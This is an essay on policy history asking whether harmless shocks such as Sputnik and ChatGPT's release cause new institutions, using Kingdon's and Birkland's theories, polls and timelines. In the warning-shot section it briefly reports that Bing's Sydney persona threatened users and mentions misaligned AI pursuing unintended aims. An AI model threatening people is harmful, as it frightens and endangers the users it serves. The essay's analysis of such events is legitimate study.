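# Shocks Without Disasters as Triggers for New Institutions, from Sputnik to ChatGPT

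## Sputnik, ChatGPT and the claim that links them

A non-catastrophic shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that does little or no direct harm but changes what people think a technology can do or permit. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), the usual example is OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. New public institutions followed each event within about a year. Some writers on AI policy find such cases hopeful because they suggest that governments can act on a technology's dangers before it has killed anyone. Others think governments will act only after a disaster.

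### Two launches

Sputnik 1 was an aluminium sphere 58 centimetres across, with four whip antennae and a radio that beeped. It weighed 83.6 kilograms, orbited the Earth about every hour and a half, and fell out of orbit after three months. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, the historian Roger Launius calls it "decidedly unspectacular".

The rocket mattered more than the satellite, because a rocket that could put such a weight into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. NASA's *The Dawn of the Space Age* lists this among the public's fears. Project Vanguard, the American satellite programme, planned a first payload of only 3.5 pounds (1.6 kilograms), about a fiftieth of Sputnik's weight. Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, heard the news on the radio during a barbecue at his Texas ranch and later recalled that "the sky seemed almost alien". Many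 Americans had taken their country's technological lead for granted and now thought the Soviet Union was ahead, though Launius calls that gap an illusion.

Specialists had expected the satellite. In the summer of 1955 the American and Soviet governments each announced that they would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, traces the warnings that reached President Eisenhower. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could launch one before the end of that year. In May 1955 the National Security Council had also expected "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever nation went first. The CIA has an obvious interest in this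 account, but it released the documents along with the article.

Officials knew that a Soviet satellite was coming but not when, and the public knew almost nothing. James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser after the launch, later wrote that Americans were more alarmed because they had not known how much their own country had in preparation. Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", but few believed him.

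It is less certain whether the surprise amounted to panic. In the NASA essay, Launius describes hysteria and a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. But in an interview in Scientific American, he said that the launch caught the public off guard but people were not "running around with their hair on fire". A NASA monograph by David Portree (1998) describes some Americans who went outside that evening to look for a moving light, and others who stayed in to watch the first episode of a television comedy.

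ChatGPT was something people could use themselves. It is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more, with a chat window. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview" and listed its faults in the announcement, including plausible but wrong answers. Sam Altman, the company's head, called it "an early demo of what's possible". Anyone with an account could ask it to explain an idea or find the fault in a piece of code, and judge the reply without help from an expert.

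OpenAI had already released an image generator, DALL·E, to much less effect. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) suggests three likely reasons for the difference: more jobs involve writing than drawing, people find machine-written text harder to recognise than machine-made pictures, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave ChatGPT commercial weight. The study does not test these explanations, but it does show who reacted and when, using 3.8 million Twitter posts from the first two months after ChatGPT's release. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and to approve, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and have more doubts. Opinion became more negative mainly because sceptics joined, and much less because enthusiasts changed their minds.

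The technology was largely familiar to people in the field. ChatGPT came from a family of models that had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had used the same methods on an earlier model, InstructGPT. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, which one of its researchers had believed was sentient. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind, Google's sister company, had recently introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that the underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". LeCun worked for a competitor, but OpenAI's own account of the methods supports much of his remark.

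The size of ChatGPT's audience surprised even its builders. According to an account reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) report in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 1955, by contrast, American officials foresaw that a first satellite would impress the world, although Eisenhower discounted this.

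Neither launch hurt anyone. ChatGPT did cause disruption within months, as teachers and companies rewrote their rules on cheating and confidential data, respectively. Families have since sued over suicides they link to AI models, but those suits came too late to explain what governments did in 2023.

Writers usually credit Sputnik with three institutions: NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958; the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon; and the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into schools and universities. The list for ChatGPT is longer and less definite. TIME magazine's review of AI policy in 2023 began with the chatbot's first million users and went on to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October, the AI Safety Summit that opened two days later at Bletchley Park in England, the UK's AI Safety Institute,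 and the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on 8 December. Others add the American AI Safety Institute, the later summits in South Korea and France, and AI laws in states such as California and New York.

### Kinds of institution and kinds of power

Sociologists use the word "institution" broadly. Wang and colleagues count the family and religion as institutions because they are durable systems of social rules. In debates about technology policy, the word more narrowly means a lasting public body, programme, statute or regular international process, rather than a speech or a one-off pledge. Five kinds of institution come up often in these debates.

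A research agency spends public money to discover or build things. Congress charged NASA to "plan, direct, and conduct aeronautical and space activities", while ARPA mostly pays others to do its research. A regulator can forbid, license or fine. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a new drug off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and works. A testing body, such as an AI safety institute, measures and reports. AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to block a release. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, which may found an agency, fund a programme or impose duties directly on companies. A summit series brings governments together at intervals to negotiate declarations and promises.

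These institutions differ most in whether anyone has to obey them. A body with binding powers can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing, while an advisory body can only test, publish and recommend. The AI Act is binding. As negotiators agreed it, a company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 7% of its global revenue. The Bletchley summit relied on persuasion. AI companies described their safety policies there, but TIME noted that none of them let outside testers check the data used to train its models. Biden's executive order fell between the two. Many of its provisions instructed government departments to write guidance or reports, and experts told TIME that stronger rules would need an act of Congress.

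Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that laws with enforceable obligations draw organised opposition from the industries they affect, while a new advisory institute meets little resistance and can build expertise for later use. If so, counting the institutions that follow a shock may be misleading, because the easiest ones to create also have the least power over companies.

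An institution's purpose is separate from its power. An acceleration institution exists mainly to develop or spread a technology faster, while a safety institution exists mainly to test, limit or respond to its dangers. NASA had a large budget and real authority over its own programmes, but it was not founded to restrain rocketry.

### The argument from Sputnik

Some people doubt that a shock without a disaster will be enough to make governments act on AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of a leading AI company told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Chernobyl was the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in 1986. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from the London policy institute Chatham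 House, takes a milder version of this view. It finds that current economic and political incentives make international coordination on AI nearly impossible, and advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis and for the chance to coordinate after it.

The argument from Sputnik is a reply to people who think this way. It is reconstructed from several writers who hold parts of it, some of whom reject other parts. It has five premises.

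1. A shock without a disaster can open a policy window, which is the political scientist John Kingdon's term for a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.
2. The shock causes the institutions that follow. Plans already under way do not explain them.
3. Those institutions last after public attention has moved on.
4. ChatGPT was a shock of the same kind as Sputnik.
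5. What such a shock builds will serve safety.

The conclusion is that AI safety institutions need not wait for a disaster.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, comes closest to stating the full claim. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. The essay uses Sputnik as its main example and argues that such events "open a policy window to change course before it is too late". It only partly supports premise 4, that ChatGPT resembles Sputnik. It counts ChatGPT among the "legible events" that let people take stock of AI, but maintains that society still behaves as if it had had no warning shot. It also rejects premise 5, at least as a general rule, and says of the American response to Sputnik that "it led to a sprint".

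Premise 1 has other defenders. Leicht thinks a policy window opened in late 2022, before most of the seriously harmful capabilities had appeared. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sees a new window after a more recent jump in AI capabilities and wants Congress to use it for mandatory safety requirements. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so the company is asking for some of the rules that would bind it. The piece announces support for Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to endorse before the jump. Lehane is urging people to use the window for safety, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will.

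The causal claim, premise 2, is common in short histories. NASA's history page says that Sputnik's launch "led directly" to the agency's creation, and DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, presents both NASA's founding law and the education act as results of the launch. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis after the generative AI releases of late 2022 and early 2023. Chatham House argues instead that crises in general speed up the use of existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch".

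Fewer writers argue for premise 3, that the results last. Launius observes that NASA has directed American human spaceflight since its founding. Leicht hopes that the AI safety institutes will still be credible when the next window opens, but doubts that much else from the first one will last.

A post in the newsletter The Real AI, also titled *Warning shots*, defends the conclusion without relying on Sputnik. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have grasped before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas AI could kill them too. The conclusion might therefore be true even if the argument from Sputnik fails.

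If "need not wait" means only that a disaster is not strictly necessary, one sound example is enough to prove the claim. But people who plan campaigns or draft bills need shocks to produce safety institutions often enough to be worth preparing for, and a single success in 1958 would be weak evidence of that. The word "institutions" is also ambiguous. Britain set up a body to test AI models within a year of ChatGPT's release, without a disaster. The executive in Russell's story presumably knew that, but was talking about regulation, which means binding power. The conclusion is much easier to accept if an advisory testing body counts as a safety institution than if only a regulator does.

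## What counts as a shock without a disaster

"Shock" needs to be defined as carefully as "institution". A useful definition identifies shocks by what happens at the time, before anyone knows what governments will do. If a shock is any event that people later credit with leading to a new agency, then premise 1 of the argument from Sputnik, that shocks can open policy windows, is true by definition and no help to anyone planning a campaign.

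### Focusing events

Political scientists have a similar term, "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced it in 1984 and used it loosely for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined it more narrowly in 1997. Under his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and people can reasonably see it as harmful or as "revealing the possibility of future harms". Those harms fall, or could fall, on a particular area or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

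The phrase about future harms covers events that hurt nobody, but most of the research concerns events that did hurt people. Birkland's early work measured the size of an event by such things as deaths and property damage, and Sputnik would score zero on that scale. The theory therefore allows for non-catastrophic shocks, but the research offers little evidence about them. The two terms also differ slightly in meaning, because a focusing event must at least suggest harm, whereas many people may welcome a non-catastrophic shock.

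### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's larger theory explains how an event might lead to a law. He based it partly on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and partly on an older theory of how organisations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the older theory as the idea that problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

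Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as the government's business. They may notice it in statistics such as the unemployment rate, in feedback on an existing programme, or because of a focusing event. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals from many rough ideas, favouring those that look technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values (Schiff, 2023, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*). The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds power.

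Even when all three streams are favourable and a policy window opens, someone still has to join them by persuading officials that a particular proposal solves the problem people are focused on. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They have to act quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can develop a solution, so the proposal may have to exist beforehand. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

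This is a problem for premise 2, which denies that plans already under way explain the new institutions. A shock acts mainly on the problem stream. If Kingdon is right, a plan will nearly always be under way before a successful shock, because a shock without one usually fails to produce change. The premise can survive in a weaker form, in which the plan existed but without the shock would never have been adopted, or would have become law years later or on a smaller scale. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reaches a similar view of focusing events in general. They can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they do not "by themselves create new politics and policies".

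### Disasters, near misses, warning shots and trends

A disaster kills, injures or ruins people. A near miss is an accident that stops short of disaster, through luck or because a safeguard worked. Sputnik was not a near miss, because it orbited and transmitted its radio signal as its builders intended.

"Warning shot" is harder to define because writers on AI use it in different ways. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* applies it to events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence of the danger, often by doing harm short of human extinction. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires a public display of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. An event that killed thousands could be a warning shot under either definition, but ChatGPT's release would not meet the second because it was not a display of misalignment.

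The essayist Gwern objects to the whole category of warning shots, arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Some people saw this as a sign of worse to come, and others saw it as a minor bug. If Gwern is right, anyone listing warning shots must first decide who is right about the danger. The term "non-catastrophic shock" mostly avoids this problem, because people can agree that an event surprised the public while disagreeing about what it meant.

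People may respond more to a harmless event they understand than to a fatal one whose cause they dispute. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines deaths that AI may or may not have caused, followed by a muddled national debate and less concern the next time. Elmore argues that an effective warning delivers "a jolt to the gut", and describes feeling one on first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. One person's reaction proves little, but the point about disputed causes is a good one.

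A slow trend lacks the suddenness of a shock. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 transformed the agendas of Congress and the news media but does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over months. They admit that the boundary is blurred. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated so quickly that governments experienced them much like sudden events. AI has borderline cases too. Test scores that rise a little every month are a trend, but a product that suddenly shows the public several years of that progress is a shock, even if specialists learn nothing new from it.

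### Four kinds of shock

Non-catastrophic shocks differ in what people learn from them, and so probably in what people then ask of governments.

A rival's achievement, such as Sputnik, shows that another country can do something one's own cannot, and the obvious response is to catch up. A public release, such as ChatGPT, gives a new ability to anyone who wants it, so attention turns to the company responsible and to what its customers might do. An exposed weakness shows that something people rely on is easier to break than they had thought, so they demand repairs. The Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988, is one example, and some people would add Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026 with unusual skill at finding software flaws. When someone crosses a moral line, as many people thought scientists had done by cloning Dolly the sheep, people often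 demand a ban first.

One event can be two kinds of shock. Sputnik was a Soviet achievement, but it also showed that American cities were vulnerable to missiles. Whether people see an event mainly as a rival's achievement or as a sign of their own vulnerability may determine whether the institutions created in response prioritize speed or safety.

### An accident and a film

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and some of its fuel melted. The accident caused enormous alarm, but very little radiation escaped, and Birkland notes that it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Measured by casualties, it was a shock without a disaster, but "near miss" describes it better because a partial meltdown is the early stage of the disaster people feared.

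The lack of victims affected the politics. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was quite willing to discuss the accident before Congress, where its supporters argued that the plant's layers of safeguards had worked. The oil industry could not make a similar argument after the tanker Exxon Valdez polluted the Alaskan coast in 1989. Its representatives appeared before Congress less often after the spill, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. If nobody has died, opponents of new rules can present the event as a success. This is even easier after a harmless demonstration, where nothing has failed.

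A film is a different kind of hard case. *WarGames* (1983), about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, had a large audience and could change minds about what computers make possible. Kingdon would probably have called it a symbol. Birkland now wants to leave symbols out of the definition, because people make and spread them all the time and they have no definite time and place. Even Kingdon thought that symbols mostly reinforce a worry people already have, as when the CAT scanner came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. If a film leads an official to ask whether its plot could really happen, it is best to treat the answer as the shock, rather than the film.

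The distinction is not absolute, since Birkland also argues that large events themselves become symbols, and that each side then gives them whatever meaning suits its policy.

### Was ChatGPT a shock?

ChatGPT easily meets most of the definition because it appeared on a single day, drew an exceptionally large audience, and reached politicians and the public at the same time. It meets Birkland's stricter standard less well. Birkland reserves "focusing event" for events that the major actors don't control and so can't plan to their advantage, but OpenAI chose the launch date. Birkland is also wary of counting technological changes that look sudden but have built up over time.

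Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat the launch as a focusing event and describe it as a carefully staged occasion designed to attract mass participation. But OpenAI's employees made low guesses about its first week, so the company most likely planned the release without expecting the shock. In the study's Twitter data, 1.6 million users in 117 countries had posted about ChatGPT by 1 February 2023. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more critical. However, Rauchfleisch and colleagues assume that the launch was a focusing event and do not test it against other launches, and their Twitter data do not show how legislators reacted.

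*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked elected officials of American counties, towns and cities the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The first had 524 respondents in April and May 2022, and the second had 504 in May and June 2023.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
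| Think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

These are large changes for one year, and Republican officials moved from minority to majority support. Still, most officials favoured regulation before ChatGPT existed. With only two measurements a year apart, we cannot tell whether support was already rising, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. GPT-4, Google's Bard, and the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion also came out in the same period. The survey is therefore consistent with the AI releases of 2022 and 2023 changing officials' minds, but it does not isolate the effect of ChatGPT. The officials surveyed are also local and do not write federal law.

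Legislators also paid more attention to AI. Hatz and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, while the number of state bills rose more than fivefold to 191. Only 14 of those state bills became law that year.

### Three tests of cause

Suppose an institution appears after a shock. Three tests help to decide whether the shock caused it.

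The first is timing. The decision to create the institution should come after the shock, while people are still paying attention. Birkland's studies looked for effects within two years, though he accepts that some effects fade sooner or last much longer. The date that matters is that of the first serious proposal for the institution, which may be long before it opened. Timing alone is a weak test because many things happen in any two years.

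The next criterion is content, meaning whether the institution deals with what the shock revealed. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which strengthened criminal law against terrorism, before any commission had investigated the attacks. Birkland observes that the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years. Aviation laws did address the obvious weaknesses, airport screening and cockpit doors, but they also included a wide range of older proposals. A poor match does not prove that the shock had no effect, since the attacks explain why the Patriot Act passed when it did, even though much of its text came from older campaigns.

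The hardest test is what would probably have happened without the shock. The popular story that the Three Mile Island accident destroyed the American nuclear industry fails this test. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident. The Exxon Valdez spill does much better. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil pollution, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A bill's earlier failures are good evidence that it needed a push. If support was already growing steadily, the shock may have sped up the bill's passage by only a few months.

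### Shocks that led to little

Even a shock that passes all three tests is little evidence of how often shocks lead to new institutions. Most people have heard of Sputnik partly because of NASA. Writers who start from famous institutions and look for the event that came before will find many successes and miss the shocks that governments ignored, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Birkland describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers can tell how much an event focused attention only by looking back at its effects. DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters fail to produce much mobilisation, and they cite research suggesting that windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem, seldom after one event. If that is true of disasters, there is little reason to expect events that hurt nobody to prompt action more often.

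Deep Blue contrasts with Sputnik. In May 1997 this IBM computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match that made news around the world. The result was sudden and harmless, and it changed what people thought a machine could do. Yet writers on AI policy do not trace any major agency or statute to it. Kingdon's streams may explain why. The match did not present governments with an obvious problem, since a chess computer threatened hardly anyone's safety or job, and no group had a proposal ready that the match would help to promote. An American company's machine had also beaten a Russian, so Americans had no foreign lead to fear.

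GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, failed to become a shock for a different reason. Programmers were impressed, but OpenAI at first offered it only to approved applicants, through an interface for software developers. Rauchfleisch and colleagues contrast this type of limited release with ChatGPT's open web page. There was therefore no moment when the public and policymakers discovered GPT-3 together. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well within Birkland's two years, but it had set out the plan in a white paper in February 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. Officials in Washington were mostly focused on economic benefits and international competition. Schiff analysed 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found that the events and statistics they cited overwhelmingly concerned these two subjects.

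GPT-3 is better described as a capability that never became a shock than as a failed shock. Comparing it with ChatGPT is unusually informative because the same company built both on related technology. Easier public access probably explains much of the difference in reaction, but not all of it, because ChatGPT was also better at following instructions and arrived after a year of popular image generators. A company's choice about how to release a model can therefore affect whether governments notice it.

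### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with a human range of mental abilities. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% reacted.

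Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving the building becomes respectable. Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will do the same for AI. Experts misjudge even their own breakthroughs. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. Whenever a machine passes a milestone, people can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as many did with chess. Anyone waiting for an agreed signal will therefore wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's statement that "you can either act despite that, or not act".

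The literal claim has held up well so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones that machines have passed without general agreement that AGI was imminent. Its example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and people kept arguing about whether AGI was near. A commentator quoted in *AI #162*, a 2026 newsletter, thought the most common view among governments and civil society in middle-sized powers was still that AI was "hitting a wall". Dean Ball, also quoted there, thought American elites were changing their minds but would change back if progress appeared to stall.

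In 2023, however, governments founded testing bodies and held a summit without agreeing on whether AGI was near, so they did not need an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. *Preparing for a warning shot* accordingly argues that the old assumption of no useful warning is weaker than it used to be. Even *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, answers "Maybe" and urges people to prepare.

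The 2017 essay also raises a more serious objection to the argument from Sputnik. Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure", under which a government incompetent enough to ignore an obvious danger will not become competent the next time it is prompted to act. The Oil Pollution Act is a counterexample, since DeLeo and colleagues judge that it substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. But officials can want to act before they know enough. Most of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed wanted AI regulation, though 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

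## Whether Sputnik caused NASA and ARPA

NASA and ARPA are the most famous examples offered for premise 2, that the shock caused the institutions that followed, but both had roots that predate Sputnik. NASA grew out of an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, and ARPA resembled a plan for central military research that a House subcommittee had proposed in 1954.

### A year of shocks

The main events took almost exactly a year.

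| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik 1 reaches orbit |
| 3 November | Sputnik 2 reaches orbit carrying a dog, Laika |
| 7 November | Eisenhower names James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser |
| 20 November | Neil McElroy, the new Secretary of Defense, tells Congress he plans a special agency for satellite and space research |
| 21 November | Eisenhower sets up the President's Science Advisory Committee |
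| 25 November | Lyndon Johnson opens Senate hearings on missiles and satellites |
| 6 December | An American Vanguard rocket explodes on its launch pad |
| 31 January 1958 | Explorer 1, the first American satellite, lifts off |
| 7 February | McElroy establishes ARPA |
| 5 March | Eisenhower approves a plan for a civilian space agency |
| 2 April | Eisenhower asks Congress to create it |
| 15 May | Sputnik 3 reaches orbit |
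| 29 July | Eisenhower signs the National Aeronautics and Space Act |
| 1 October | NASA opens |

The events often grouped together as Sputnik include three Soviet satellites and a humiliating American failure. According to *One Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of David Portree's monograph for NASA, the furore over the first launch took several days to build. Sputnik 2 was about six times as heavy as Sputnik 1. The American Vanguard rocket then rose about a metre in front of the world's press, fell back and exploded. NASA's *65 Years Ago* recounts that the blast threw the tiny satellite clear and that engineers recovered it, slightly battered.

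According to Portree's monograph for NASA, the explosion gave new impetus to the search for a national space programme. Sputnik 3, which weighed 1,330 kilograms, came too late to inspire the NASA bill but gave Congress another reason to hurry. DARPA's *History and Timeline* lists a Soviet intercontinental missile as well as the first two Sputniks as causes of ARPA's founding. This fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which suggests that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem. Because there were several shocks, 1957 is weaker evidence that one harmless surprise is enough to trigger a new institution.

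### What existed before

American satellites would almost certainly have reached orbit without any Soviet example. By October 1957 the United States had two ways of launching one. Vanguard, the official programme, used a rocket developed by the Navy. The Army had a missile team in Alabama under the German engineer Wernher von Braun, whose Jupiter-C rocket could launch a satellite with modest changes. As a backup to Vanguard, the Army and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California adapted the rocket and built Explorer 1 in only 84 days. The Air Force was also working on reconnaissance satellites. *Response to Sputnik*, a chapter of an official NASA history, concludes that the United States was "not far behind" and had a definite lead in space science, thanks to ten years of research with small rockets.

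The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) did research for aircraft makers and the armed forces, much of it in wind tunnels. Its budget approached $100 million a year in the 1950s, but its reputation had suffered. It had missed the jet engine, which British and German engineers developed first, and the Air Force and industry no longer fully supported it. *Response to Sputnik* cites a historian who thinks NACA might well have died without the space programme.

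Before Sputnik, the Army, Navy and Air Force were already running separate missile programmes and fighting over who would control future weapons. In 1954 a House subcommittee, the Riehlman Committee, recommended that the Secretary of Defense directly run a basic research programme, including work that none of the services needed yet. In May 1957 the US Chamber of Commerce went further and proposed putting all military research under the Secretary.

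Scientists had also called for changes before Sputnik. In June 1956 Killian told a Senate committee that the arms race had become largely a race in military technology, and that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers than the United States. He wanted more basic research, better scientific education (the subject of a 1958 law) and closer ties between scientists and the military. In Kingdon's terms, these proposals were already in the policy stream when Sputnik changed the problem stream.

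### A calm president and an alarmed Congress

Eisenhower's reassurances in October followed a memorandum from John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, who argued that the satellite's value to mankind would long remain "highly problematical". Eisenhower was no more excited in private. He told Republican leaders on 4 February 1958 that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than be able to hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He was willing to try a Moon shot with an existing rocket but didn't want to spend unlimited sums on "glamor performances".

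Eisenhower did act quickly to get scientific advice. On 15 October he met a committee of scientists who already advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, and told them he had often felt the need for such help. Within weeks he had appointed Killian, moved the committee to the White House and enlarged it. Sputnik gave him the occasion to create something he already wanted. The enlarged committee, called the President's Science Advisory Committee, lasted into Richard Nixon's presidency.

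Congress was more vocal. Johnson's Preparedness Subcommittee heard 73 witnesses, including Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, who said the government had not accelerated its rocket programmes since Sputnik 1 and had no need to. Johnson replied that Americans could apparently have adequate defence and eat their cake too, "and even have whipped cream on it".

Johnson had not taken up the issue at once. George Reedy, then one of his senior aides, tells the story in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), the transcript of a 1992 workshop. Reedy let the matter "vegetate" for about two weeks. Then Charles Brewton, a former aide to another Democratic senator, visited him in Texas and argued that space could "clobber the Republicans", bring tremendous advances and make Johnson president. Reedy was convinced, sat up most of the night reading,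 and wrote Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. Brewton and Reedy were acting as what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, though they did not yet have a plan for an agency.

Reedy considered the Space Act one of only three or four major laws of the century that originated in Congress rather than with the president. *Response to Sputnik* partly supports this, saying that Congress's determination helped goad Eisenhower into making a proposal. But Reedy had worked for Johnson and was speaking more than thirty years later, and the dates don't support his account. Eisenhower spoke publicly of a civilian space agency on 13 November, twelve days before Johnson's hearings began, and those hearings did not directly examine how to organise a space programme. Reedy also remembered Eisenhower wanting as much military control as possible, but the bill Eisenhower sent to Congress put civilians in charge.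 Congressional pressure probably did more to hurry the administration than to give it the idea.

### Who was frightened?

*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) provides the best contemporary evidence on public opinion. It summarises two talks given a year after Sputnik's launch. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, had collected surveys from before and after the launch. The next morning, the New York Times ran a three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel put a short article on page three. Michael thought the Sentinel's coverage was closer to how much importance most Americans gave the launch.

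Six months before Sputnik's launch, half the public had never heard of an earth satellite. In a Baltimore survey, 60% had heard of satellites but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were, and these figures barely changed after weeks of newspaper coverage. Gallup found that Sputnik surprised only about half of Americans. In Minnesota, 65% of those polled thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days.

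Sputnik caused some public concern. Half of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago saw it as a blow to American prestige, though 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Politicians had judged the public mood from the amount of news coverage and what commentators said.

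These polls used different questions and different samples, some of them from a single city or state. Raymond Bauer, the other speaker, used trade to show how easily such figures mislead. In 1945 most Americans wanted to keep tariffs, yet 75% favoured extending a law whose purpose was to lower them. Still, several pollsters got similar results, and none found panic. The historian Erik Conway reaches a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, likening the first American reaction to the muted one in the Soviet Union.

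Officials had other reasons to worry about prestige. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), written less than two weeks after the launch, reported that allies feared a shift in the military balance and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. The analysis was informal, and the agency had a professional interest in prestige because its job was to promote the United States abroad. Still, Eisenhower could have had grounds to respond even if he believed that ordinary Americans were fairly calm.

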